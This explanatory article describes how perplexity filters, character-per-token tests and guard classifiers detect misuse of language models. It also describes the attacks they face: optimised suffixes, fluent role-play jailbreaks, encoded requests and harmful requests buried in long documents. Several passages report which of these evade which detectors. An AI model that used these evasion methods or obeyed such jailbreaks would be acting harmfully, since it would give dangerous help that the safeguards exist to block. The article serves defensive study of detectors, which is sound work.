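# Activation probes, perplexity filters and guard classifiers for detecting misuse of language models

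## What a misuse detector reads and how it is judged

A misuse detector is a program that runs alongside a language model, called the protected model, and estimates whether someone is trying to get harmful help from it, such as instructions for making a weapon or breaking into a computer network. A perplexity filter does this by measuring how improbable a prompt is as text. A guard classifier is a second model that reads the conversation and judges whether it is harmful. An activation probe, or probe, is a small classifier that works from the numbers the protected model computes internally as it processes the prompt.

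### Why developers add detectors

Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but people get around this training with jailbreaks, which are requests written so that a model answers what it was trained to refuse. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a safety note on the company's GPT-6 Astra model, reports a refusal rate of 91.5% on OpenAI's own set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer model still fails to refuse about one attempt in twelve, and an attacker can try more than once. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) turn to detectors in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* because they consider current refusal training not robust enough by itself.

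Cunningham, Peng and colleagues point out in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that further hardening a model risks side effects on its other abilities and makes later patches harder, whereas a developer can change a separate detector without changing the model. A separate detector may also fail on different prompts than the model does. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training the model's biology refusals separately from the classifiers to "decorrelate" the safeguards, in the hope that a prompt that defeats one will not automatically defeat the other.

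The response to a flag varies. The system may refuse the request outright or cut an answer off partway. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), classifiers on the model's activations can stop an unsafe answer during generation, and users can retry prompts on a less capable model. In other cases, a flag only triggers a more careful check. In a month-long trial on live traffic reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Flags can also count against an account. OpenAI applies stricter refusals and wider monitoring to accounts it assesses as higher risk, and it bans some users.

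How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens after a detector flags a prompt. Escalating a harmless prompt uses a little computing time, refusing it leaves the user without an answer, and mistakenly banning the user does much more harm. OpenAI acknowledges that its checks will sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

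A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a series of layers, each of which updates every token's vector and mixes in information from earlier tokens. A token's vector after a given layer is called a hidden state, or activation. After the last layer, the model uses the latest token's hidden state to compute a probability for every possible next token. It then picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

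Because of this mixing, a hidden state carries context. The word "charge" starts as the same vector everywhere, but a few layers later its hidden state differs between a question about phone batteries and one about explosives. In a cost estimate, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues assume a model of 46 layers with 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, or about 188,000 numbers per token. The protected model must compute all of them to answer, so a probe adds only its own small calculation.

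### Text or hidden states, unusualness or harmfulness

Detectors differ in whether they read the text or the protected model's hidden states, and in whether they score how unusual the input is or how closely it resembles inputs that someone has labelled harmful.

| | Scores unusualness | Scores learned harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the text | Perplexity filter | Guard classifier |
| Reads the protected model's hidden states | Distance-from-normal score | Activation probe |

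Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, describe the difference between the columns as two questions, "is this safe?" and "is this something I've seen before?" A harmfulness score is trained on labelled examples, so it works on a new kind of attack only to the extent that the attack resembles earlier ones. An unusualness score needs only harmless examples, so it can catch an attack that nobody has anticipated. However, it also flags harmless text that is merely strange, and it provides little evidence of misuse when someone makes a harmful request in everyday words.

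Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, argue for relying on unusualness alone. Their detector learns what safe text looks like from about 40,000 harmless prompts, with no harmful examples in training. It reads text through separate embedding models, which turn a passage into a single vector. They argue that jailbreaks must depart from natural language to work, which is plausible for machine-made gibberish but much less so for a short, direct question. Their benchmark results are strong, but the safe and harmful test texts come from different collections, so the detector may partly be responding to differences between the collections that are unrelated to harm.

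Distance-from-normal scores measure how far a prompt's hidden states lie from those of ordinary harmless prompts. The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to deviations in directions where the harmless prompts vary little. *TrajGuard* (2026) applies it to selected layers of chat models such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

### Kinds of input

A single accuracy figure can hide that a detector does well on one kind of input and badly on another, so this section distinguishes three kinds of harmful input. A plainly worded harmful request asks directly for what the person wants. An optimised suffix is a string, found by automated search, that an attacker appends to such a request; it usually looks like gibberish to a reader. A fluent jailbreak wraps the request in ordinary language, such as a role-play or a piece of fiction. Kramár and colleagues made fluent jailbreaks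 for testing by having a model write each attack into a narrative. They then checked that the resulting answers were still harmful, since a rewrite can turn a malicious prompt into an innocent one.

Encoded text is a request or answer written in a cipher, a character encoding or substitute words. Disguising text this way can make the model's answers less accurate, and so less useful to the attacker. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, under two attacks that break a request into scattered fragments and obscure the answer. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other. They take the gap between the two as a warning that attackers can probably find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

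A harmful request can also sit inside a long document of unrelated material. Kramár and colleagues placed such requests before, after and between whole code repositories. The harmless prompts they built in a similar way averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In a prompt that long, a harmful request adds very little signal for a detector that averages over the whole text.

Harmless inputs matter just as much, because they cause the false alarms. Some are requests on dangerous topics that share vocabulary with attacks, such as a student's question about how the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax worked or a programmer's request to check code for security holes. Others have no dangerous content but are unlike what the detector's builders expected, such as text in a rare language or a pasted log file.

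Feng and colleagues tested detectors on harmless but unusual text, using 500 harmless conversations that they machine-translated into Swahili. Their guard classifier flagged none of them. Adding a perplexity score to the guard raised the false alarm rate to 10.9%, and adding a Mahalanobis distance, computed from the guard's hidden states, raised it to 98.4%. That rate fell to 7.6% when they added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data that define "normal" for the distance score. A developer can therefore fix the problem with few examples, but must first notice the false alarms and identify what kind of harmless text causes them.

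### Error rates when harm is rare

Most detectors give each input a score, S(x), and flag the input when the score exceeds a threshold t. This leaves room for two kinds of error:

- false-positive rate = P(S(x) > t, given that x is harmless), the share of harmless inputs that the detector flags;
- false-negative rate = P(S(x) ≤ t, given that x is harmful), the share of harmful inputs that it misses.

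Raising the threshold lowers the false-positive rate and raises the false-negative rate, so neither rate is very informative without the other. Researchers commonly fix the false-positive rate and measure how much misuse the detector catches. Feng and colleagues fix it at 1%, while Cunningham, Wei and colleagues calibrate most of their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. Ganguly and colleagues instead require the detector to catch 95% of harmful inputs and report the resulting false-positive rate.

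A false-positive rate also depends on the harmless inputs in the test. When Kramár and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash as a guard classifier, it flagged 0.3% of ordinary short coding prompts and 14.09% of harmless cybersecurity requests.

Papers most often report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of harmful inputs caught against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful input scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUROC is attractive because it doesn't require choosing a threshold.

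That is also its weakness for misuse detection, because harmful prompts are rare. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 prompts, of which 100 are harmful, and its detector catches 90 of those. At a 1% false-positive rate, the detector also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless prompts.

| False-positive rate | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
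| 1% | 9,999 | 90 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 90 | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 90 | 47% |

Suppose a share p of prompts is harmful, and a detector catches a share d of them with a false-positive rate of f. The share of its flags that are right is then pd / (pd + (1 − p)f). When p is one in ten thousand, the term with f dominates the denominator. At a 1% false-positive rate, even a detector that caught every harmful prompt would be right in only about 1% of its flags, but cutting the false-positive rate tenfold would make each flag about nine times as likely to be right.

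The rate of one harmful prompt in ten thousand is invented but plausible. OpenAI forecast that about 8.6 in every 100,000 conversation turns with GPT-5.6 Sol would break its harassment policy. That forecast counts the model's outputs before any outside safeguard acts on them, rather than users' prompts, but the rate is of the same order of magnitude. Rarer kinds of misuse, such as work on biological weapons, may well make up a far smaller share of prompts, and every row of the table would then look worse.

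On one benchmark of offensive language, Ganguly and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 2.0%, compared with 75.2% for the best rival method. On the million prompts above, 2.0% would still mean about 20,000 false alarms. Systems for live traffic aim for much lower rates. Anthropic's original *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) raised the refusal rate on a sample of 5,000 user conversations by 0.38 percentage points, and its successor flagged 0.05% of queries, or 500 per million. Kramár and colleagues chose their threshold by weighting false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

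Ranking misuse detectors by AUROC can put the worse one first. Suppose one detector scores an unusual 1% of harmless prompts above every harmful prompt, and the other 99% below. Its AUROC is 0.99, but at a 0.1% false-positive rate it catches nothing. A second detector scores 90% of harmful prompts above every harmless one, but its scores for the remaining 10% are indistinguishable from those for harmless prompts. Its AUROC is 0.95, yet it catches 90% of harmful prompts with almost no false alarms. A company screening a million prompts should prefer the second detector.

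Cunningham, Peng and colleagues reject ordinary AUROC as unreliable at low false-positive rates and instead compute the area under the curve with false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10% on a logarithmic scale, so the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports that when developers update a deployed model but keep the old probe and threshold, the false-positive rate can shift while AUROC hardly moves.

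The most important property of a detector is how much harm it catches at a very low false-positive rate, which is harder to measure than AUROC. Feng and colleagues set their threshold for a 1% false-positive rate on 2,160 harmless conversations, so about 22 of them score above it. At 0.1%, only about two would, and one more or fewer would change the measured rate by about half.

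## How perplexity filters score a prompt

A perplexity filter uses a language model to measure how improbable a prompt is. This reference model can be the protected model itself or a much smaller one. Alon and Kamfonas (2023) used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*.

### From token probabilities to a score

Language models use next-token probabilities to generate text, but the same probabilities can score text that already exists. The filter does this in five steps:

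1. The reference model reads the prompt x, a sequence of n tokens x₁, x₂, …, xₙ.
2. For each token xᵢ, the filter takes p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), the probability that the model gave to that token after reading the earlier ones.
3. It converts each probability into a negative natural logarithm, measured in nats, so improbable tokens get large values. A token with a probability of 1 in 20 gets about 3 nats, and one with a probability of 1 in 2,981 gets 8.
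4. It averages these values over the prompt and takes the exponential of the average, which gives the perplexity.
5. It flags the prompt if the perplexity exceeds a threshold.

As a formula:

PPL(x) = exp( −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

A perplexity of 20 means that the tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as the roll of a fair twenty-sided die.

In a short text, a single odd token can dominate the average. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives GPT-2 perplexities of 136.60 for "This film is good", 237.38 for "This film is bad" and 1,044.97 for "This film is goodd". The typo raises the score far more than reversing the meaning does.

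A perplexity threshold only makes sense for the reference model it was chosen for. Models differ in their training data and in how they split text into tokens, so each gives the same prompt a different perplexity. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) criticises perplexity filters for this reason and proposes a score based on n-grams (short sequences of tokens), which doesn't depend on any particular language model.

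There is a statistical reason to expect perplexity to work well on gibberish. Suppose a prompt of n tokens is either ordinary text, with the probabilities that the reference model gives, or a random string in which each of the V tokens in the vocabulary is equally likely at every position. The logarithm of the ratio between the two likelihoods is

Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) − n log(1/V) = n (log V − log PPL(x)).

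For prompts of a given length, this ratio depends only on the perplexity. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, then implies that no test can catch more random strings than a perplexity threshold at the same false-positive rate. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) makes this point and tests the score on 128 machine-optimised strings, which a model's owner can use to recognise copies of the model. With Llama-3.2-1B as the reference model, perplexity separated these strings almost perfectly from real user queries in WildChat. The same score works on optimised suffixes because they also look enough like random strings, though neither kind of string is uniformly random.

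### Dilution and windows

Averaging over the whole prompt can hide a short stretch of gibberish. Suppose a request contains 100 ordinary tokens at 3 nats each, followed by a 20-token optimised suffix at 8 nats each:

| Text scored | Tokens | Average | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 100 | 3 nats | about 20 |
| Suffix alone | 20 | 8 nats | about 2,981 |
| Whole prompt | 120 | 3.83 nats | about 46 |

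With a threshold of 1,000, a filter that scores the whole prompt misses the suffix because the prompt's perplexity is well below the threshold. At these values, the filter would catch the suffix only if the request had five tokens or fewer.

A windowed filter avoids this by computing the perplexity of short stretches and using the highest result as the prompt's score. In the example, a window that falls inside the suffix scores about 2,981, so the filter flags the prompt. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) divided prompts into consecutive chunks of ten tokens. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* describes a method for detecting individual adversarial tokens.

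Longer windows dilute a short suffix, but shorter windows are more sensitive to single rare words. If a surname has a negative log-likelihood of 12 nats and its neighbours have 3 each, a ten-token window containing it has a perplexity of about 49, while a two-token window has one of about 1,800. Jain and colleagues compared several lengths and found that ten tokens worked best on average.

Scoring by window also makes false alarms more likely, because a single high-scoring window is enough to flag the prompt. Suppose each harmless ten-token window has a 0.1% chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others. A prompt of 1,000 tokens contains 100 windows, so its chance of a false alarm is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. For the harmless prompts of more than 900,000 tokens that Kramár and colleagues built, a false alarm would be practically certain. To keep the false-positive rate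 fixed, a developer has to raise the threshold for longer prompts, which makes a suffix in a long document harder to catch.

### The first tests on optimised suffixes

Researchers proposed perplexity filters for language models in 2023, soon after the publication of a program that searches for jailbreak suffixes. Alon and Kamfonas used this program to generate 1,407 prompts from 67 harmful requests. Nearly 90% had a GPT-2 perplexity above 1,000, and the rest scored above 200, except for some that still ended in the program's starting suffix, a row of identical punctuation marks. Those scored below 18 because repetition is easy to predict, but they did not work as jailbreaks in the tests, and Alon and Kamfonas set them aside.

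For comparison, Alon and Kamfonas scored about 175,000 harmless prompts from seven collections. Some had perplexities ten times as high as those of the attacks, so they concluded that a perplexity threshold alone would cause too many false alarms. But the harmless prompts with extreme scores were often very short, and a prompt with a suffix is fairly long. They therefore trained a second classifier on perplexity and length in tokens, using LightGBM, a program that combines many small decision trees. This classifier could treat a high perplexity differently in a three-word prompt and a forty-word one.

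They compared the two approaches using the F2 score, which combines precision P, the share of flags that are right, with recall R, the share of attacks caught:

F2 = 5PR / (4P + R)

The F2 score gives recall more weight than precision. On test prompts without human-written jailbreaks, a perplexity threshold of 1,000 reached an F2 of 91.6%, and the two-feature classifier reached 99.1%. The classifier caught 355 of 359 suffix attacks and, judging from its F2, raised only about one false alarm among some 26,000 harmless prompts. The test prompts came from the same seven collections as the training prompts, so the false alarm rate may be higher on prompts from other sources. Including length as a feature would also do little to stop the classifier from flagging a harmless prompt that is both long and strange, such as a pasted error log.

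Jain and colleagues tested plain and windowed filters on five chat models of about 7 billion parameters, using each model as its own reference. They set the threshold at the highest score of any request in AdvBench, a collection of plainly worded harmful requests. All of these requests therefore passed without a suffix, and the test measured only whether the filters detected the suffixes added later. The windowed filter caught practically all suffix attacks on all five models, and the plain filter let through only 1% on one model. When the suffix search also aimed for low perplexity, about 20% of the resulting prompts passed the windowed filter. Lowering perplexity further made the attack ineffective.

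False alarms were a bigger problem. The plain filter flagged an average of 6.3% of ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval, a set of prompts for comparing chat models, and the windowed filter flagged 8.9%. The windowed rate ranged from 2.5% with ChatGLM as the reference model to 16.2% with Guanaco. Jain and colleagues called it untenable to drop about one in ten harmless queries.

A different threshold can considerably reduce false alarms on ordinary English. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection*, a guide to the company's NeMo Guardrails software, describes a filter that uses GPT-2 Large to compute the perplexity of a prompt's beginning and end. The filter skips prompts of 20 words or fewer, which exempts many of the short, odd messages that caused problems for Alon and Kamfonas. At its default threshold of 1,845.65, it catches 49 of 50 prompts with optimised strings and flags 0.04% of harmless ones.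 NVIDIA set the threshold at the second-lowest score among those same 50 prompts, which guaranteed that detection rate, so it isn't an independent test. The false-positive rate is more informative, but it was measured on English text, and NVIDIA warns of significantly more false alarms on other languages and on code.

### Harmless text with a high perplexity

Alon and Kamfonas found high scores among harmless prompts that contained program code, mathematical expressions, misspellings, irregular symbols or non-English words. Their filter could not compute a perplexity for short replies such as "thanks" or "433", because a score requires at least one earlier token from which to predict the next. Such replies are ordinary in conversation, so a filter should score them together with the preceding messages or skip them.

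Identifiers such as serial numbers and passwords cause a more fundamental problem, because even a larger reference model can't learn to predict random characters. Some tokenizers split long numbers into groups of three digits. If the digits are random, each group is one of 1,000 equally likely possibilities, so even a perfect reference model would average a perplexity of 1,000. A ten-token window filled with such a number would therefore score around the threshold that Alon and Kamfonas found best for suffixes.

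A model trained on a rare language can predict ordinary text in it, but GPT-2 was trained mainly on English web pages, so it assigns low probability to ordinary sentences in Swahili. The false alarms that perplexity caused in Feng and colleagues' Swahili test fit this pattern. A multilingual reference model or a separate threshold for each language should help, but the developer then needs harmless examples from every language that users write in.

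### Fluent jailbreaks

The main weakness of perplexity filters is that many jailbreaks read like ordinary text. In 2023, Alon and Kamfonas collected 79 jailbreaks that people had written for GPT-4 and found that they had perplexities similar to those of harmless prompts. Their two-feature classifier caught none of the 23 jailbreaks in its test set.

Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, examined the same weakness with current models. They gathered 100 fluent jailbreaks from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit, GitHub and Discord, and added some of their own. The prompts used role-play, invented personas, hypothetical scenarios and similar framings. They tried each prompt on six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, including Gemma 4, Qwen 3.6 and Granite 4.1, and applied a filter with ten-token windows at five thresholds, which gave 3,000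 records. The perplexity score stayed at or below the threshold in all of them. In 346 records the model had complied with the harmful request, according to a guard classifier whose judgements were partly checked by people.

The count of 3,000 overstates the experiment's size because the same 100 prompts recur for every model and threshold. Granite 4.1 accounted for 260 of the 346 successes. The thresholds were ratios between 2 and 10 rather than raw perplexities, so they aren't directly comparable with the threshold of 1,000 in the earlier work. A separate heuristic based on token ratios filtered 803 records in which no perplexity score exceeded the threshold. The audit doesn't report a false-positive rate for the perplexity filter.

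The result follows partly from how Pratap and colleagues chose their prompts. They studied only attacks written as fluent text with perplexity in the ordinary range, so a filter that flags unusual perplexity was bound to do badly. The audit therefore can't measure what share of all attacks a perplexity filter misses, but it does show that such prompts are easy to find in public and that some still work on recent models. The attackers did not need to adapt to the filter, since the prompts were already in circulation.

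Lowering the threshold would catch more jailbreaks, but only by also flagging every harmless prompt in the same range of scores. If fluent jailbreaks and harmless prompts have the same distribution of perplexities, a threshold that catches 90% of the jailbreaks also flags 90% of the harmless prompts. The detection rate d then equals the false positive rate f, and the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, pd / (pd + (1 − p)f), reduces to p, the share of harmful prompts in the traffic. A flag would be no more informative than picking a prompt at random. Pratap and colleagues report that their jailbreaks scored below the harmless average, in which case a flag would be worse than a random pick.

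A more capable reference model would not help detect fluent jailbreaks either. It would predict fluent text better, so it would give lower perplexities to both jailbreaks and harmless prompts. The likelihood ratio from earlier compares ordinary text with random tokens, and a fluent jailbreak belongs with the ordinary text. The jailbreak is harmful because of what it asks for, which the score doesn't measure.

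One could instead flag prompts that are unusually long and fluent, since role-play jailbreaks often contain lengthy instructions. NVIDIA's software includes a test that divides a prompt's length by its perplexity and flags high values. At the default setting, it catches 31.19% of a mixed collection of jailbreaks and flags 7.44% of harmless prompts. If 100 of a million prompts are again harmful, the test would catch about 31 of them and raise about 74,000 false alarms. NVIDIA found that many false alarms resembled the long instructions developers write to set up a chatbot, so length and fluency are weak evidence of a jailbreak.

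### Counting characters per token

Encoded text is another kind of odd input, and much of it can be detected with less computation than perplexity requires. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) divides the number of characters in a prompt by the number of tokens. Most tokenizers build their vocabulary by repeatedly merging character sequences that often occur together in a large body of text, so common words end up as single tokens, while a word in cipher breaks into several short ones. In one example, a 613-character passage takes 128 tokens in plain English, or 4.8 characters per token, and 294 tokens after a simple letter-substitution cipher, or 2.1 characters per token. The prompt has to be tokenized for the protected model anyway, so the test adds almost no computation.

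Zychlinski and Kainan encoded each of about 20,000 English prompts in five ways: reversed text, a letter-shift cipher, letters replaced by similar-looking digits, binary code and Base64, a standard encoding of data as letters and digits. The best thresholds for telling plain prompts from encoded ones lay between 2.69 and 2.92 characters per token for the tokenizers of Qwen 3, GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, with an accuracy of 99.7% to 99.9%.

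Those accuracies are less reassuring for live traffic than they look. Five-sixths of the test prompts were encoded, but almost no prompts to a real service are. An accuracy of 99.8% on roughly 120,000 prompts leaves about 240 errors, and if all of these were false alarms, the false-positive rate on plain prompts would be about 1.2%. The thresholds were also chosen on the same data. The plain prompts were all English, so the results provide little evidence of how the filters handle code, log files or legitimate Base64 data, which programmers routinely paste into chats.

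Ordinary Chinese and Arabic also have few characters per token, so the test mistakes them for encoded text. Zychlinski and Kainan propose a second check with GPT-2's tokenizer, which often splits a single Chinese character into several tokens. The check decodes each token separately and adds up the lengths. When characters have been split, the total is greater than the length of the original text, whereas for English the two are equal. This identifies the script, so a developer can exempt such text from the main test. Zychlinski and Kainan did not study encoded Chinese or Arabic.

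Averaging dilutes an encoded passage embedded in normal text, just as it dilutes a suffix. The proposed solution is again a sliding window, demonstrated on an example with five-token windows but without error rates. In a comparison using three small reference models, perplexity alone did not clearly separate plain and encoded prompts, but adding characters per token did. One likely reason is that some encodings are quite predictable, such as binary code, which has only two digits. Like perplexity, characters per token fails to detect fluent jailbreaks, because ordinary words have a normal number of characters per token.

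### Remaining uses

Perplexity and characters per token are most useful as signs that a prompt needs another check. Jain and colleagues suggest passing high-perplexity prompts to other defences instead of rejecting them. For example, a second model could paraphrase the prompt, which tends to destroy an optimised suffix while preserving the meaning of a harmless question. If the filter flags a harmless prompt by mistake, the user still gets an answer, though perhaps a slightly worse one.

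It makes more sense to run perplexity tests alongside a detector that responds to meaning than to use them in its place. They can add evidence about gibberish and encodings that the other detector may not recognise. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Detection Heuristics* presents the tests as a fast, low-compute alternative to having a language model check every prompt, but replacing that check is risky because plainly worded requests and most fluent jailbreaks would pass unchecked.

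Jain and colleagues also think perplexity filters could help identify malicious users. A single strange prompt may be a pasted log file, but an account that repeatedly attaches gibberish to harmful requests is probably trying out optimised suffixes. Alon and Kamfonas count a prompt as an attack even if the model's defences stop it, since the user may succeed later.

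## How separate guard classifiers work

A guard classifier, unlike a perplexity filter, classifies text by its meaning, so its developer has to define what counts as harmful and train the classifier to recognise it.

### From a written policy to a decision

Many current guards follow the pattern of Llama Guard, which Meta released in December 2023. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, built it from the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a general language model:

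1. They wrote a policy with six categories of harm, such as criminal planning and illegal weapons, and described what is unacceptable in each.
2. They took prompts from an Anthropic dataset on harmlessness and had a Llama model write answers, including some refusals. In-house experts labelled 13,997 pairs, marking the prompt and the answer separately as safe or unsafe and naming the category.
3. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on three-quarters of the pairs. Given the policy and a conversation, the model learned to write "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the violated categories.
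4. For the score, they used the probability that the verdict begins with "unsafe": S(x) = p("unsafe" | policy, x).
5. A developer who uses the guard picks a threshold for this score.

During training, Inan and colleagues randomly left categories out of the policy. When they left out the category an example violated, they relabelled the example as safe. This trains the guard to apply the policy it is given instead of a fixed definition of harm. The examples included 3,915 prompts on criminal planning but only 89 on suicide and self-harm, so the guard's reliability probably varies between categories.

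A score of 0.9 doesn't mean that a live prompt has a 90% chance of being harmful. If a guard has learned well from data in which a share π of the examples is harmful, Bayes' rule gives

log( S / (1 − S) ) = log( p(x | harmful) / p(x | harmless) ) + log( π / (1 − π) ).

The last term depends only on the mix of training examples. About half of Llama Guard's prompts were safe, so the term is nearly zero, and a score of 0.9 means that the text is about nine times as likely among harmful examples as among harmless ones. If one live prompt in ten thousand is harmful, a prompt with that score has only about a 0.09% chance of being harmful. A developer therefore needs to measure false alarms on ordinary traffic to choose the threshold, which will usually be far above 0.5.

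The training mix also affects how strict a guard is at a given threshold. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), by Alibaba's Qwen team, describes how doubling the proportion of safe examples made a guard reclassify some borderline texts from unsafe to safe. This is consistent with the formula, because twice as many safe examples halve the odds S / (1 − S), lowering a score of 0.6 to about 0.43.

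The Qwen team used this effect to find disputed cases. They trained one model with extra safe examples and another with extra unsafe ones, and labelled a text "controversial" when the two disagreed. Developers can run the finished guard in a strict mode, which counts controversial texts as unsafe, or a loose mode, which counts them as safe.

### Fixed categories, supplied policies and prompted models

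Developers who want a ready-made guard can choose from many sizes. *TRACE* (2026) and *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), which both compare guards, cover most of those in this table:

| Guard | Released | Parameters | Definition of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 2024 | 1 or 8 billion | 14 fixed categories |
| WildGuard | 2024 | 7 billion | Fixed categories |
| Llama Guard 4 | 2025 | 12 billion | Fixed categories, for text and images |
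| Qwen3Guard | 2025 | 0.6, 4 or 8 billion | Nine fixed categories, three severity levels |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 2025 | 21 or 117 billion | Policy supplied by the developer |
| Granite Guardian 4.1 | 2026 | 8 billion | Ten types of risk in three groups |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 2026 | 0.6 or 8 billion | Accepts custom categories |

Newer guards haven't necessarily displaced older ones. *SingGuard-NSFA* reports that in July 2026 the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 had 5.31 million downloads on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, compared with 446,000 for the largest Qwen3Guard. Downloads are only a rough guide to which guards companies run on live traffic.

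A guard with fixed categories is convenient if its developer's idea of harm matches the user's. Qwen3Guard's benchmark results show how much this matters. On ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot prompts, the 8-billion-parameter model's F1 score (which weights precision and recall equally) is 68.9% in strict mode and 82.8% in loose mode. On Aegis, another benchmark, strict mode does better, with 91.4% against 76.0% in loose mode. The order reverses because the people who labelled the two benchmarks set different thresholds for what counts as harmful.

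The headline average of 90.0% on English prompts uses whichever mode did better on each benchmark. A company would have to pick one mode without knowing the correct labels, and either mode alone averages about 86%. That is close to WildGuard's 85.8% and slightly below the 87.0% of PolyGuard-Qwen, another 7-billion-parameter guard.

Other guards receive the policy as text each time they judge something, so a developer can change the rules without retraining. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two models that reason about a supplied policy before giving a verdict. The smaller has 21 billion parameters but uses 3.6 billion for each token, according to Microsoft's *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*. TechInformed reports that OpenAI acknowledges two limits: classifiers trained on large labelled datasets can still do better on some complex risks, and the models can be too slow and compute-intensive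 to run on everything.

Guards with fixed categories and guards that accept custom policies differ partly in degree. *TRACE* lists the original Llama Guard as not accepting custom categories, but Inan and colleagues put the policy in its prompt and report that it worked with new policies without further training. A guard that accepts a new policy also may not follow it. *UniGuard* (2026) puts PolicyGuard-4B and DynaGuard-8B in a separate group because their developers trained them specifically to detect policy violations.

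Instead of training a classifier, a developer can ask a general-purpose model whether a prompt is harmful. This takes minutes to set up and draws on the model's general knowledge. However, a one-word verdict has no adjustable threshold. Unless the model's provider reveals token probabilities, the developer can only make the guard stricter or looser by rewording the question, which makes it hard to reach a chosen false-positive rate.

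### Training data from a constitution

Labelling thousands of examples by hand is slow, and a new kind of threat may require new labels. For the original *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic generated most of the data from a constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language that describes harmful and harmless categories. A constitution on chemical weapons, for example, lists buying restricted chemicals as harmful and explaining high-school chemistry as harmless.

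A model trained to be helpful but not to refuse writes requests for each category, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes accidental refusals. The labels come from the categories, so changing the constitution and rerunning the process produces a new training set. The harmless categories are needed to limit false alarms, because without them a classifier could learn to flag all chemistry.

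These first examples are mostly direct and well written, unlike many attacks. Sharma and colleagues therefore translate or paraphrase them, change the surrounding instructions, insert them into known jailbreak formats, or combine several of these changes. The transformations preserve the meaning, so each variant keeps the original's label. Training on many versions of the same request makes the classifier more likely to learn the request itself than its wording. A model also generates new attacks, including long documents and conversations with several turns, and outside contractors supply ordinary harmless prompts.

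The Qwen team addressed the same problem by pairing examples with almost identical wording, such as how to make a bomb and how to make a cake, so that the guard wouldn't treat "make" as a sign of danger. The team combined labels from several Qwen models by voting. It trained Qwen3Guard on more than 1.19 million examples, partly synthetic and partly labelled by people, which is about 85 times as many as the original Llama Guard had.

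Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned Claude 3.5 Haiku on the chemical-weapons data and used it to guard the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The guarded system blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for Sonnet alone. The test attacks used techniques absent from the training transformations. Larger classifiers, more data and more kinds of transformation generally improved detection.

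The fine-tuned classifiers also blocked more attacks than Claude 3.5 Sonnet prompted to act as a guard, whether Claude received only instructions, reasoned step by step or saw 32 examples. The classifiers added fewer refusals and less computation. This comparison covers one narrow subject, and Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds using their own jailbreak data, but it is good evidence that training a smaller model can work better than prompting a larger one.

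In a bug bounty for an early prototype, an estimated 183 active participants spent about 4,700 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets detailed answers to nearly all questions in a dangerous field. No participant got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. But the prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which was too much for any company to accept. The later version refused far less traffic and had passed automated tests, but it had not been through the same human trial.

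*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a constitutional classifier with freely available weights, though it checks only prompts.

### Prompts, answers and exchanges

An input classifier reads the prompt before the protected model answers. It can block a request before the model produces any harmful text, but it works without the model's response, so it may flag a request that the model would have refused anyway. It can also miss a harmful request when signs of its purpose are scattered through a long document.

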